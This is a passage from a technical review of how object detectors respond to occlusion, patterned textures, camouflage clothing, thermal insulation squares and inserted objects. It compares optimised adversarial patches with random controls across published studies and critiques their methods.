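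If so, the panel covered very different things. An aeroplane's box is often mostly sky, with the fuselage across the middle, so a central panel would hide much of what identifies the aeroplane. A television is already a flat rectangle, and a grey panel on its screen looks rather like a set that is switched off. Nobody has tested these explanations on the table's data, but they would account for the wide range. They would also mean that a loss measured on people can't be applied to other objects.

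### Printed posters

Wu and colleagues found that when people held real posters, the optimised ones still lowered detection results more than the three controls (the white sheet, the Seurat crop and the upside-down patch), but detectors differed widely. The most robust was R50-FPN, a version of Faster R-CNN, whose results fell only slightly even with the optimised posters.

FCOS was the most vulnerable detector. It scores each point partly by how close the point is to the centre of an object, and the team suggested that a poster over a person's middle disturbs this score. But the white sheet and the other two controls also covered the middle and did not fool FCOS. So covering the middle can't be the whole cause, though it may have made the optimised patterns more effective.

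The team inferred from the upside-down poster's poor results that optimised patches exploit specialised behaviour the detector has learned, rather than a general weakness to textures of that kind. The test is good because turning a poster upside down keeps its colours, contrast and level of detail the same. However, the upright patch resembles a crowd of standing figures, and these are turned upside down too. A detector trained mostly on upright people might respond to upright figures in any picture, optimised or not. The Seurat poster is partial evidence against this explanation, since its figures were upright and it also did poorly, but two posters are a small sample of all textures.

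All the patches had less effect on paper than in digital tests. The artificial edges of a pasted patch might have made it more effective, so the team tested this by laying paper patches on printed photographs and photographing the result. These patches were only slightly more effective than the posters, so the team attributed most of the difference between the digital and paper results to the camera and its image processing. For the same reason, the 15.6-point drop that the pasted grey control panel caused in YOLOv2 may overstate the effect of a real panel.

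### How much of a person can disappear

Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, directly measured how the hidden area affects detection. They collected 724 images of 820 pedestrians who were between 0 and 99% hidden, with at least 55 people in each band of ten percentage points. Some of the covering objects were in the original photographs, and the team pasted in others. They used the positions of body parts to estimate how much of the body's surface was visible. Most earlier test sets had relied on a person's judgement and two or three broad categories.

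Seven older detectors generally kept finding people until about half the body was hidden, then began to lose them quickly, but RetinaNet started to fail when about 30% was hidden. Whether the head was visible made little difference to this decline. False detections didn't increase much as more of the body was hidden.

A grey panel reduces detection more than this would suggest. Bayer and colleagues used square patches half as wide as the shorter side of a person's box, which cover one eighth of a box twice as tall as it is wide. They put a patch at the centre of roughly half the people in COCO's validation images and scattered others at random positions. The grey patches lowered YOLOv10b's average precision for people from 0.59 to 0.52.

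The two results conflict less than they seem to. The figure of one half refers to whether a detector finds a person at all, whereas both studies report COCO-style AP, which also falls when the detector finds a person but draws the box around only the visible part. Gilroy and colleagues also saw AP decline with occlusion. In addition, many people in COCO are already small or cut off before anyone adds a patch.

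The percentage of an object that is hidden is an incomplete measure of how hard the object is to recognise. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) compared solid grey boxes with grey lines spread across the object, at matching levels of occlusion. Recognition models performed worse with the lines. The colour was the same, so the arrangement of the hidden area must have made the difference. If detectors behave like these models, a railing might disrupt detection more than a panel that hides just as much.

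### Controls on newer detectors

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) uses control patterns that look more like something a person might wear. A Voronoi pattern colours each pixel to match the nearest of a set of scattered points, producing angular patches like those of splinter camouflage. The control patterns used 256 random points and a fixed palette. The optimised patterns used the same palettes, but a program moved the points to lower YOLOv10b's scores. The ranges below cover five palettes.

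| Where the pattern went | Person AP, random pattern | Person AP, optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A patch inside the person's box, COCO | 0.45 | 0.39 to 0.42 |
| The clothes of computer-generated people (3DPeople) | 0.59 to 0.70 | 0.26 to 0.29 |
| The same people on other backgrounds | 0.86 to 0.89 | 0.38 to 0.51 |

The paper does not report AP without a pattern. If the baseline is the 0.59 that Bayer and colleagues measured for the same detector on COCO, a random pattern lowers AP by about 0.14 and an optimised one by 0.17 to 0.20. The random pattern would then cause 70 to 82% as much loss as the optimised one. This is only a rough estimate, because the patches differed in size and placement between the two papers. The attack was also weak on COCO, where it could move the points but not choose the colours.

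Why do random patterns leave AP so much lower on COCO than on 3DPeople? The paper's explanation is that a patch placed in a box covers the edges of the person, while a pattern on the clothes leaves the outline intact and becomes part of the person. This fits the idea that the COCO loss is largely occlusion. But some of the gap has nothing to do with the patterns. Moving the same patterned people to new backgrounds raised AP from 0.59–0.70 to 0.86–0.89, probably, according to the paper, because cutting them out left a strong border. Without a clean baseline for each set, nobody can say how much of the remaining difference the placement explains. (Patterned clothing has a literature of its own, which the next section takes up.)

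In another test, similar to the upside-down poster, optimised patterns were repainted in a different palette, which kept every shape and changed only the colours. All the repainted patterns did about as much damage as random ones, so the optimised shapes alone gave no advantage. Shifting one colour slightly weakened the optimised patterns less.

*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest losses from noise among recent control tests. The team trained YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN to recognise 21 snacks and 10 kinds of fruit for automatic checkouts, then pasted patches at random positions inside the products' bounding boxes.

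| Detector and products | mAP, no patch | mAP, noise | mAP, strongest hiding patch | Share of the loss that noise also causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, snacks | 0.996 | 0.659 | 0.079 | 37% |
| YOLOv5, fruit | 0.994 | 0.603 | 0.065 | 42% |
| Faster R-CNN, snacks | 0.996 | 0.456 | 0.331 | 81% |
| Faster R-CNN, fruit | 0.994 | 0.267 | 0.106 | 82% |

(The study's own results include rows called "Gray Patch" and "Random Patch". These are optimised patches named after the image that the optimisation started from, and a reader could easily mistake them for controls.)

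As with the grey panel in 2019, a cover that nobody had optimised harmed Faster R-CNN's detection far more than YOLO's. The two tests used different products and different versions of YOLO, so this looks like a difference between the two designs, or at least between the usual ways of training them. The cause is unclear. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Faster R-CNN and its relatives resist optimised patches because they generate more candidate boxes, and so have more chances of a correct detection. That doesn't explain why covering an object with plain noise should affect them more than YOLO.

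These losses occurred even though some of the training images had blanked-out areas. But the noise patch had almost no effect on a physical shelf. Na and colleagues put one on a single snack and one on a single fruit, and YOLOv5 named the product correctly in all but four of 150 video frames for the snack and all but two for the fruit. Optimised patches hid snacks in 69.1% of frames on average and fruits in 77.6%. Two products are too few to contradict the digital result, particularly since consecutive frames are nearly identical, but the contrast suggests that the digital losses may not predict losses on real shelves.

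*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested detectors on patches computed to fool classifiers, without adjusting the patches for any detector. The patches lowered YOLOv8's mAP from 36.69 to 33.41 and a Faster R-CNN's from 36.88 to 33.62. The reported comparison has no grey control, so occlusion alone might explain the loss of about three points. Adding natural image noise to the patched images lowered the scores to 15.87 and 20.89, a much larger drop than the patches had caused.

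Open-vocabulary detectors can fail differently when something hides their target, by confidently marking the wrong place. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) reports tests of Grounding DINO, a similar detector called OWLv2, and SAM 3, which outlines objects on request. Each had to find a named object, such as a can, in images from a robot's camera while other objects blocked the view. Under heavy occlusion, the share of confident detections that landed on the target fell to near zero for all three.

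How well the scores reflected this varied by detector. The correlation between score and how much of the target was visible was 0.45 for OWLv2, 0.25 for SAM 3 and 0.00 for Grounding DINO, whose scores stayed high when its box was in the wrong place. Even with the target in full view, Grounding DINO's top box had an average overlap of only 0.32 with the correct one, because it tended to enclose the whole group of objects. Counting missed detections by score alone would overlook such failures, because the detector still reports the object's name with a high score.

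## Textures that cover an object: clothing, camouflage and animal coats

A poster hides part of the person behind it, so its effect on a detector always includes some occlusion. Replacing a plain shirt with a patterned one changes only the surface and leaves the person's outline, face and hands in view, so if a detector then misses the person, the pattern is the likely cause. The same is true when a photograph of a horse is edited to give the horse a giraffe's coat, although the editing can also remove shading and other detail inside the outline.

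Changing an object's surface should affect detectors more if they recognise objects mainly by texture than if they rely mainly on shape. Most research on whether models rely on shape or texture has used classifiers rather than detectors.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave people and networks a *cue-conflict test*, in which each picture combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. The team made 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday classes using *style transfer*, which repaints one image in the texture of another. One picture showed a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50, a convolutional network that many detectors use as a backbone, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

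The result of the test is a single number:

shape bias = answers matching the shape / (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three other networks of the time. The networks' preference for texture became known as *texture bias*. The formula for shape bias ignores answers that match neither cue, which were common because many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. A network that picks the shape 22 times, the texture 78 times and something else 100 times still has a shape bias of 22%.

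One possible reason for texture bias is that most photographs in ImageNet, the collection used for training, can be classified without using shape. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only squares of 9 by 9 pixels included the right class in its top five answers for 70.0% of the photographs, against 92.9% for the normal version. The team then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%.

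They also used the retrained networks as backbones for the detector Faster R-CNN. Its mAP50 was 70.7 with an ordinary backbone and 75.1 with one trained on both original and repainted photographs, then tuned on the originals. The team argues that shape helps a detector more than texture does because bounding boxes follow an object's shape. But the detector scored only 70.6 with the backbone trained only on repainted images, which had the 81% shape bias. A stronger shape bias was therefore not enough to improve detection, and the gain may have come from the more varied training images.

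### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out three faults in the test:

- The borrowed textures also contain colours and pieces of shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which outlines from the texture image remain visible.
- The texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives it more space than the shape.
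- People answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), every model's shape bias rose as the background texture became fainter. A coat or a shirt ends at the wearer's outline, so it would probably mislead a network less than the textures in the cue-conflict pictures, which also cover the background.

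Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict test with one that removes one kind of information at a time. To remove texture, they smoothed away fine detail but kept strong edges. To remove local shape, they cut each picture into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the squares. They measured how much of their original accuracy networks and people kept. A traditionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% without texture but 28% without local shape. Without local shape, a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%, the newer network ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%, and people kept 76%.

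These results don't contradict the finding from the cat with elephant skin as much as the two titles suggest. A network may perform well when texture is missing and still follow texture that indicates the wrong class. A horse with a giraffe's coat has conflicting shape and texture, so the older test is the closer comparison, despite its faults. Burgert and colleagues might also count part of the giraffe pattern as local shape, because their smoothing would probably preserve the strong edges of its large patches.

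Newer backbones seem to depend less on texture. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025), which measures accuracy on shape and texture separately, still found a texture bias in convolutional networks, but transformers were almost balanced, and models trained on images together with text leaned slightly towards shape.

### Repainting the objects in a detector's test set

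In *Trapped in texture bias?*, Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test on detectors. They tested 68 models, now several years old, on altered versions of COCO's validation photographs. Most of the models do *instance segmentation*, which means they trace each object's outline as well as naming it. The team repainted the whole photograph in the style of a random painting in one version, and in another they repainted only the objects, which kept the outlines sharp.

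Style transfer damages an image slightly even when it adds no new style, so the team measured the effect of this damage separately. The table gives average AP as a share of AP on the original photographs.

| What the team repainted | Damage from the method alone | Full new texture |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 58% | 18% |
| Objects only | 72% | 47% |
| Objects only, large objects | 87% | 56% |
| Background only, large objects | 96% | 101% |

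When only the objects were repainted, the new texture lowered AP from 72% to 47% of the original value, a loss of about a third of the remaining performance. The loss was similar for large objects, from 87% to 56%. Repainting the background did not lower AP for large objects. The models therefore depended on an object's surface, but they could also use its outline, since they did much better when the outline stayed sharp.

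This alters the object more than a printed shirt would, because it also repaints faces and hands and can erase detail inside the outline. AP doesn't show whether the models missed the repainted objects or misclassified them.

How the backbone was pretrained made little difference, though one would expect it to matter if ImageNet were the source of the problem. The model's design mattered more. Deeper backbones generally performed better, and Swin, a transformer, was generally more robust than convolutional backbones of similar size.

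### A horse with a giraffe's coat

In *Study of AI Object Detection*, Hopson, Boonthum-Denecke and Mkpong-Ruffin (2026) used textures that resemble the surface of another class, which random paintings rarely do. They used Photoshop to overlay a cheetah or giraffe pattern on pictures of a cow, a horse, a dog and an elephant. The pattern covered the whole animal, half of it, or only the body, leaving the head and legs unchanged. They then ran two detectors, YOLOv8 and the later YOLOv11, on the edited pictures. They call the patterns adversarial patches, but the patterns are not optimised.

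The horse was the only animal whose highest-scoring label changed. These are the labels and scores in the paper's tables:

| Pattern on the horse | YOLOv8, cheetah | YOLOv8, giraffe | YOLOv11, cheetah | YOLOv11, giraffe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole animal | dog 0.55 | giraffe 0.89 | dog 0.55 | giraffe 0.89 |
| Half | horse 0.82, cow 0.33 | horse 0.87 | dog 0.89, horse 0.78 | horse 0.87 |
| Body only | horse 0.63 | giraffe 0.89 | dog 0.76 | dog 0.42, giraffe 0.29 |

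Without a pattern, the horse scored 0.90 on YOLOv8 and 0.94 on YOLOv11. The body-only giraffe pattern on YOLOv8 is the most striking entry, because the head and legs were still a horse's. The researchers suggest that horses and giraffes have similar bodies and differ mainly in neck length, so the pattern can determine which label the detector gives.

The cow and the elephant kept their labels under every pattern, with scores of at least 0.90 for the cow and 0.86 for the elephant. In one picture, YOLOv11 also reported a giraffe on the half-covered cow, with a score of 0.42. The dog's top label was always "dog", but a full cheetah pattern lowered its score from 0.83 to 0.50 on YOLOv8 and from 0.93 to 0.34 on YOLOv11, which would miss the dog at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

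The top label was wrong in 8 of 48 combinations of animal, pattern, placement and detector. All 8 errors involve the same horse, and the tables appear to rest on a single picture for each combination, so this is not a general error rate for patterned animals. Another horse in another pose might still have been labelled correctly.

The overlays were also purely digital, and the study had no control overlay, such as random blotches in a giraffe's colours, to show how much harm comes from the editing itself. Loss of detail could explain a lower score for "horse", but alone it seems unlikely to produce a confident "giraffe".

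The paper gives conflicting values for one important result, YOLOv11 on the horse fully covered in giraffe pattern. The value is 0.89 in the table but 0.58 in the text, which describes it as lower than YOLOv8's 0.89. The table and text report the same wrong label. Three of the six horse entries, including this one, are identical for the two detectors, so someone may have copied them from one table to the other. The paper also concludes that simple patterns can make the detectors miss objects entirely, but every entry in its tables contains a detection.

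Before making the overlays, the researchers tested 100 unaltered animal pictures. YOLOv8 mislabelled every leopard, and in one example it labelled a cheetah as a bear. These errors may be weak evidence about the effect of patterns. The paper describes its models only as "pre-trained", but standard YOLO models are trained on the 80 classes of COCO, and every wrong label in the paper is a COCO class. COCO's ten animal classes are bird, cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra and giraffe. If the researchers used the standard models, these had no correct label for a cheetah or a leopard, and the best possible result was no detection.

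### Camouflage and printed clothes on people

The evidence on clothing is stronger, because papers on optimised clothing often test a random print for comparison. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) dressed a computer-generated person in a T-shirt and trousers with a blocky camouflage pattern. They showed the figure from 37 angles against photographs of real scenes. They counted it as evading a detector if no box had both an IoU of at least 0.1 with the figure and a score of at least 0.5.

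| Detector | Evades in random camouflage | Evades in camouflage optimised against Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.85% | 99.36% |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.50% | 92.22% |
| Deformable DETR | 5.76% | 65.11% |
| DETR | 4.95% | 36.05% |
| YOLOv3 | 3.31% | 28.21% |
| YOLOv2 | 2.10% | 18.05% |

All six detectors are older models. The tables give no failure rate for people in plain clothes, so some of the failures in random camouflage may be people the detector would have missed anyway. The reported rates are therefore best read as upper limits on the pattern's effect. Without this baseline, the higher rates for the two DETR models, which are transformers, don't show that transformers are more sensitive to camouflage.

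The failure rate for random camouflage doesn't depend much on how failure is defined. In another test on Faster R-CNN, it stayed between 1.02% and 1.10% whether a detection needed an IoU of 0.01 or 0.5 to count. For an optimised texture from earlier work, raising the required IoU from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the failure rate from 1.44% to 99.98%. The detector still drew boxes on the person, but they fitted too badly to count at the stricter threshold.

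Hu and colleagues also had the clothes made and filmed three actors turning slowly in them, indoors and outdoors. The optimised camouflage evaded Faster R-CNN in 85.94% of 192 video frames, and the random camouflage evaded it in none. The 192 frames come from only six videos of each outfit, so they are far from independent, but the result agrees with the simulations.

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) supply the missing baseline in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*. They tested two versions of Faster R-CNN on computer-generated people in 20 virtual scenes, with 18 cameras and three light levels. The people wore unaltered clothing, army camouflage with a pilot's cap and goggles, clothes covered in natural images, or clothes and accessories with eight optimised patterns.

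Army camouflage lowered the share of people detected by 0 to 6 percentage points, depending on the pose and the version of the detector. The largest drops, 4 and 6 points, were for sitting figures. Natural images lowered the share by 1 to 3 points, and the eight optimised patterns lowered it by 43 to 93. In photographs of real people, natural images lowered it by at most 2 points. The optimised patterns had to stay close to natural images, so their effect can't come from putting a picture on clothing alone.

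In the Voronoi study from the previous section, the more recent YOLOv10b also detected people in random splinter patterns well, at least against new backgrounds.

Huang and colleagues also painted patterns on cars. They photographed a Volvo and a Volkswagen in five places, at distances of 8 to 12 metres. Faster R-CNN recognised the unpainted cars every time, but recognised those with optimised patterns in only 29 of 120 photographs. The unpainted cars show that the detector works under these conditions, but comparing them with the painted ones doesn't show how much of the loss a random pattern, a military pattern or a single unusual colour would have caused.

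### Cold squares on a warm body

Random patterns do considerably more harm in thermal images, which record heat instead of visible light. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed 36 squares of insulating material, each 6 cm wide, to the inside of a coat. The coat looks ordinary to the eye, but the squares block body heat and appear black to a thermal camera. They optimised the squares' positions and angles against the detector YOLOv9 and made a second coat with the squares in random positions.

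| Clothing | Evades in simulation | Evades indoors | Evades outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.65% | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Squares in random positions | 38.19% | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Squares in optimised positions | 86.38% | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The indoor and outdoor results come from 6,000 images of volunteers turning in front of a camera, 2,000 for each kind of clothing. With the result for ordinary clothing subtracted, the random squares had an effect of about 19 percentage points indoors and 15 outdoors. That is roughly a quarter of the optimised coat's effect, and far more than any random print achieved on people in visible light.

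Some of the contrast with visible light comes from the method. Zhu and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.5, which makes failures more common, though they used it for the ordinary clothing too. They seem to have tested only one random layout. The random coat also used the number and size of squares that worked best for the optimised coat in simulation, so the detector's output may have slightly influenced its design.

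The obvious explanation for the effect is that the squares hide the warmth by which the detector recognises a person. If so, more insulation should hide people better. But in simulations with optimised positions, going from 36 squares to 60 slightly lowered the evasion rate, from 86.38% to 83.73%, and the team's earlier work found that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect. So the patchwork seems to matter more than the loss of heat. A thick winter coat also makes a body look evenly cool, whereas a body with cold squares on it is probably very rare in training images. (Reflective clothing, which affects some automatic braking systems, belongs to the later discussion of vehicles.)

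### When a texture changes the answer

A simple model can account for most of these results. Suppose a detector gives each class some points for the object's shape and some for its surface, then reports the class with the highest total.

| Object | Points for its own class (shape + surface) | Points for "giraffe" (shape + surface) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, natural coat | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 + 0 = 2 | horse |
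| Horse, random blotches | 4 + 0 = 4 | 2 + 0 = 2 | horse, with a lower score |
| Horse, giraffe pattern | 4 + 0 = 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | giraffe |
| Elephant, giraffe pattern | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 3 = 3 | elephant |

In this model, a texture produces a wrong label when it is typical of another class the detector knows *and* the object's shape already fits that class fairly well. The elephant keeps its label because its shape adds nothing to the score for "giraffe". Real networks don't separate shape and texture so cleanly, and the direct evidence for the rule comes almost entirely from one example, a horse.

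The cheetah pattern fits less well. COCO has no cheetah class, so the pattern should only have lowered the horse's score, yet YOLOv11 gave "dog" the highest score in all three placements. Perhaps the model learned to associate spots with "dog" from spotted dogs in the training photographs. If so, a texture can raise the score of a class it is not typical of, and the class names alone do not reliably show which patterns will cause detection errors.

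In visible-light images, the surface of a person's clothing probably contributes little to the detection score. Training photographs show people in every kind of clothing, so a detector is unlikely to rely on a particular fabric, and an unfamiliar print barely lowers the score. Animal coats and body heat patterns vary less, so a detector can come to depend on them. That would explain why random cold squares hide some people from a thermal detector while random camouflage hides hardly anyone from a visible-light one. It would also mean that a detector trained on a narrow set of images, such as workers in identical orange uniforms, could miss a person in a plain blue shirt.

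## Added objects that do not touch the ones they affect

Unlike a poster or a printed shirt, a chair added in the far corner of the picture does not change the pixels of the person to be detected. If the detector then stops reporting the person, this is one of the non-local effects that wide receptive fields make possible. It is harder to say how often ordinary objects cause these effects, because the main counts date from 2018 and 2019 and describe detectors of that period.

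### An elephant in a living room

Rosenfeld and colleagues cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph along its outline, pasted it into a photograph of a living room, and ran a Faster R-CNN detector on the image. They repeated the test with the elephant in many different positions. In several positions the detector did not report the elephant at all, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. With the elephant in certain places, the detector also stopped reporting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

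The team did the same with randomly chosen pairs of photographs, moving the cut-out in steps of 10 pixels, which produces about a thousand versions of a typical photograph. They ranked the versions by how many new classes appeared in the output, so the pictures in the paper show unusually large changes. In some of them, the pasted object also covers part of another object. In one, a keyboard hides part of a hot dog, and the detector labels the visible part as a sandwich and a doughnut. The covering could explain this error without any influence from a distance.

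A detector may never have seen an elephant in a living room during training. To test whether such unfamiliar combinations were the only cause of the errors, the team copied objects from one place to another within the same photograph, and labels still changed. In one case, the detector labelled a cow's foot "remote" when the foot was near a television. The team also pasted a keyboard at two places in a photograph, both far from a sign, and sent the two versions to Google's text-reading service, which returned "dog bi" for one and "La Cop" for the other. The team describes this text-reading test, which used only a couple of images, as preliminary.

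### Measuring the change

To find out how common the effect is, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved objects across 29 images in steps of 5 pixels. For each position, they paired the boxes in the original output with boxes of the same class in the new output, choosing the pairs with the largest total overlap. The score for a position is

S = (sum of the overlaps of all pairs) / max(n′ − 1, n)

where n is the number of boxes before the addition and n′ the number after it. Subtracting 1 allows for the box on the added object.

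Suppose the detector originally reports three objects. After the addition, the boxes for two of them overlap their old ones by 0.98 and 0.90, the third is no longer detected, and the added object has its own box. Both n and n′ are 3, so S = 1.88 / 3, or about 0.63. If all three boxes had overlapped their old ones by 0.98, S would be 0.98. S also falls to 3/4 if the detector puts two boxes on the added object, even if the three original boxes are unchanged.

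The table gives the percentage of positions at which the added object changed the result, for five thresholds.

| Positions included | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
| All, ignoring changes of class | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| No original object more than 20% covered | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| No original object covered | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

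At a threshold of 0.5, the added object changed the detection of an original object in 20.6% of positions. This fell to 6.7% after excluding positions where it covered more than a fifth of any object, and to 4.5% after excluding those where it covered any part of one. Occlusion therefore accounts for most of the 20.6%, and the 4.5% is the non-local effect.

The table's caption defines the threshold as the overlap two boxes need to count as the same detection, but the paper's text defines it as the lowest acceptable value of S for the whole image. If the detector loses one of ten objects and the other boxes don't move, S is 0.9. That counts as a change in every column under the caption's definition, but only at 0.95 and 0.99 under the text's. If the text is right, the 4.5% covers only severe disruptions, and the share of positions where at least one object was lost could be closer to 9%.

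The 0.99 column gives little information about missed detections under either definition. A box 100 pixels wide can shift sideways by only about half a pixel before its overlap with the original box drops below 0.99. Almost any change to an image could move a box that far, and no user would notice the shift.

The table doesn't name the detector. It gives only averages over the 29 images, so a few fragile scenes could account for most of the 4.5%.

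### How distant pixels can matter

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes and think one of them, *feature interference*, underlies most of the others. A detector classifies an object from a rectangle of the feature map that includes background as well as the object. Each cell in that rectangle also has a receptive field extending beyond it. Information about the sofa therefore mixes with information about the cat.

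Their evidence is the partly hidden cat described earlier. Its label came from a single cell of the feature map, so pixels outside the box could affect the label most directly through that cell's receptive field. But those pixels changed the label only when they were random noise, which doesn't surround real cats. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary surroundings often change a label.

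Their other explanations fit the row with no covered objects less well. The NMS chain reaction described earlier can't start there unless feature interference has already lowered a score. Another explanation is that the layers that shrink the feature map react unevenly to small shifts. This could explain why the elephant's own label changes as it moves, but it fits the effects on the cup and the book less well, because they never moved.

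The detector may also have learned which objects appear together. In one image, it reported a person near a pasted keyboard. This explanation is compatible with feature interference, because the detector can use such associations only if information from one object affects the score of another.

Saha and colleagues tested the role of the receptive field more directly, though with optimised patches. They put a patch in the top-left corner of images in which it touched no object of the class under test. YOLOv2's mAP fell from 76.85 to 56.24. They then changed the later filters of the network to a size of 1 by 1, which makes the receptive fields much smaller. The attack stopped working, with an mAP of 59.55 without the patch and 59.57 with it. This is good evidence that the patch had acted through wide receptive fields. The smaller fields also cost the detector about 17 points of mAP on clean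 images, so wide fields are clearly useful. (Whether detectors should rely on their surroundings is a dispute for a later section.)

### Nearly 300,000 test images

Wang and Su's rule that adding an object should not change the other detections is an example of *metamorphic testing*, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect.

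The program MetaOD cut 5,843 objects out of 1,000 COCO photographs and kept the largest tenth of each class. It used 500 COCO photographs as backgrounds. For each class of object in a background, it selected the cut-out of that class that looked most similar to the objects already there and resized it to match them. It then pasted the cut-out close to an existing object without overlapping any. It made ten such insertions for every object a detector had found in the background.

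When inserting an object caused a failure, the program moved that object towards the middle of the existing objects to look for other positions that caused failures. Across four commercial services and four public models, this produced 292,206 test images, of which 38,345 (13.1%) caused failures.

That percentage is slightly inflated, because the program added relocated images to the total only if they caused a failure. Without these 9,386 images, 28,959 of 282,820 images failed, or 10.2%. The table gives both percentages for each detector, along with results from a smaller pilot study that compared random positions with positions near an existing object.

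| Detector | All test images | First insertions only | Pilot, random position | Pilot, near an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 15.6% | 12.3% | 10.2% | 19.0% |
| Google | 14.7% | 11.6% | 23.2% | 29.4% |
| Microsoft | 12.2% | 9.5% | 6.4% | 14.0% |
| IBM | 11.4% | 8.8% | 4.6% | 10.1% |
| SSD MobileNet | 14.0% | 10.6% | 3.5% | 8.7% |
| SSD Inception | 13.7% | 10.6% | 12.3% | 20.5% |
| Faster R-CNN ResNet | 10.5% | 8.4% | 7.3% | 12.8% |
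| Faster R-CNN Inception | 14.0% | 10.7% | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| Total | 13.1% | 10.2% | 9.8% | 17.0% |

The failure rates of the eight detectors are surprisingly close together, between 8.4% and 12.3% for first insertions. The two-stage Faster R-CNN models did not do consistently better or worse than the one-stage SSD models. (The companies had not disclosed what kind of model their services used.)

The pilot used 50 photographs and always added a bird. All eight detectors failed more often when the bird was near an existing object than when it was placed at random, with overall failure rates of 17.0% and 9.8%. This fits the finding that a pixel's influence generally weakens with distance. The main test used the same rule for placing objects nearby, but only 10.2% of its first insertions caused failures. Google's service, for example, failed on 29.4% of nearby insertions in the pilot and 11.6%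 in the main test. This may be because a bird is out of place in many photographs, whereas the main test added objects similar to those already present. But the two tests also used different photographs, and a few scenes in which detectors fail easily can have a large effect on the results when there are only 50.

Wang and Su checked about 800 of the failures by hand and found only missed and false detections, with no objects changing class. In one traffic scene, the detector no longer found a cyclist and several cars after the program added another vehicle.

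### One lost object fails the whole image

Two later papers, *MultiTest* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) and *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), warn against tests that require identical output before and after an insertion. Boxes drift slightly whenever the input changes, so such tests would raise many false alarms. This is a fair objection to the 0.99 column in the elephant study. It applies less to MetaOD, which accepts a box if it overlaps the original well enough, for example with an IoU above 0.5.

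MetaOD's requirement of a perfect mAP is strict in another way, because one missed object among twenty fails an image. The eight detectors found an average of about seven objects per photograph, and 10.2% of the test images failed. If each failed image had lost one object, the detectors would have lost fewer than 1.5% of the objects in the test images. The true share is higher if many failures resembled the traffic scene, where several objects vanished at once. Without a count of lost objects, the 10.2% shouldn't be read as the chance that an added object hides a particular person or car.

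Neither the elephant study nor MetaOD reports testing detectors on a trivial change with no added object, such as re-saving the image with slightly different compression. Even a one-pixel shift can affect a detector, so some of the failures may come from a general sensitivity to small changes rather than from the added object.

### Objects close to the threshold

Some of the lost objects may originally have scored just above the confidence threshold. Wang and Su don't report the original scores, so their results don't show how many did.

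Saha and colleagues replaced the optimised patch in the corner with three control patches and measured AP with their very low score cut-off, so an object whose score drops just below 0.5 still counts as detected. Each patch measured 100 by 100 pixels in a 416 by 416 image, a little under 6% of its area.

| Patch in the corner | YOLOv2, mean AP over 20 classes |
|---|---|
| None | 76.04 |
| White | 76.33 |
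| Random noise | 76.20 |
| Out-of-context picture | 75.93 |
| Optimised separately for each image | 55.42 |

The three control patches changed the mean by at most 0.3 points. Changes for single classes went in both directions, and the largest was about 1.6 points. So an ordinary patch in the corner had almost no effect on how well this detector ranked its boxes.

The test is milder than MetaOD's because a corner is far from most objects. The average can also hide losses in some images that gains in others cancel out, and the detector is old. Still, the contrast with the optimised patch is large. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) achieved an even larger effect through optimisation. A single patch placed at random in the image suppressed detections across the whole scene, cutting YOLOv3's mAP50 from 40.9 to 7.2 at a threshold of 0.5.

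Even optimised patches can have little effect when they are small. When Saha and colleagues reduced theirs to 50 by 50 pixels, about 1.4% of the image, the patches lowered mean AP only from 76.04 to 73.77. An ordinary object of that size in a corner would presumably have even less effect.

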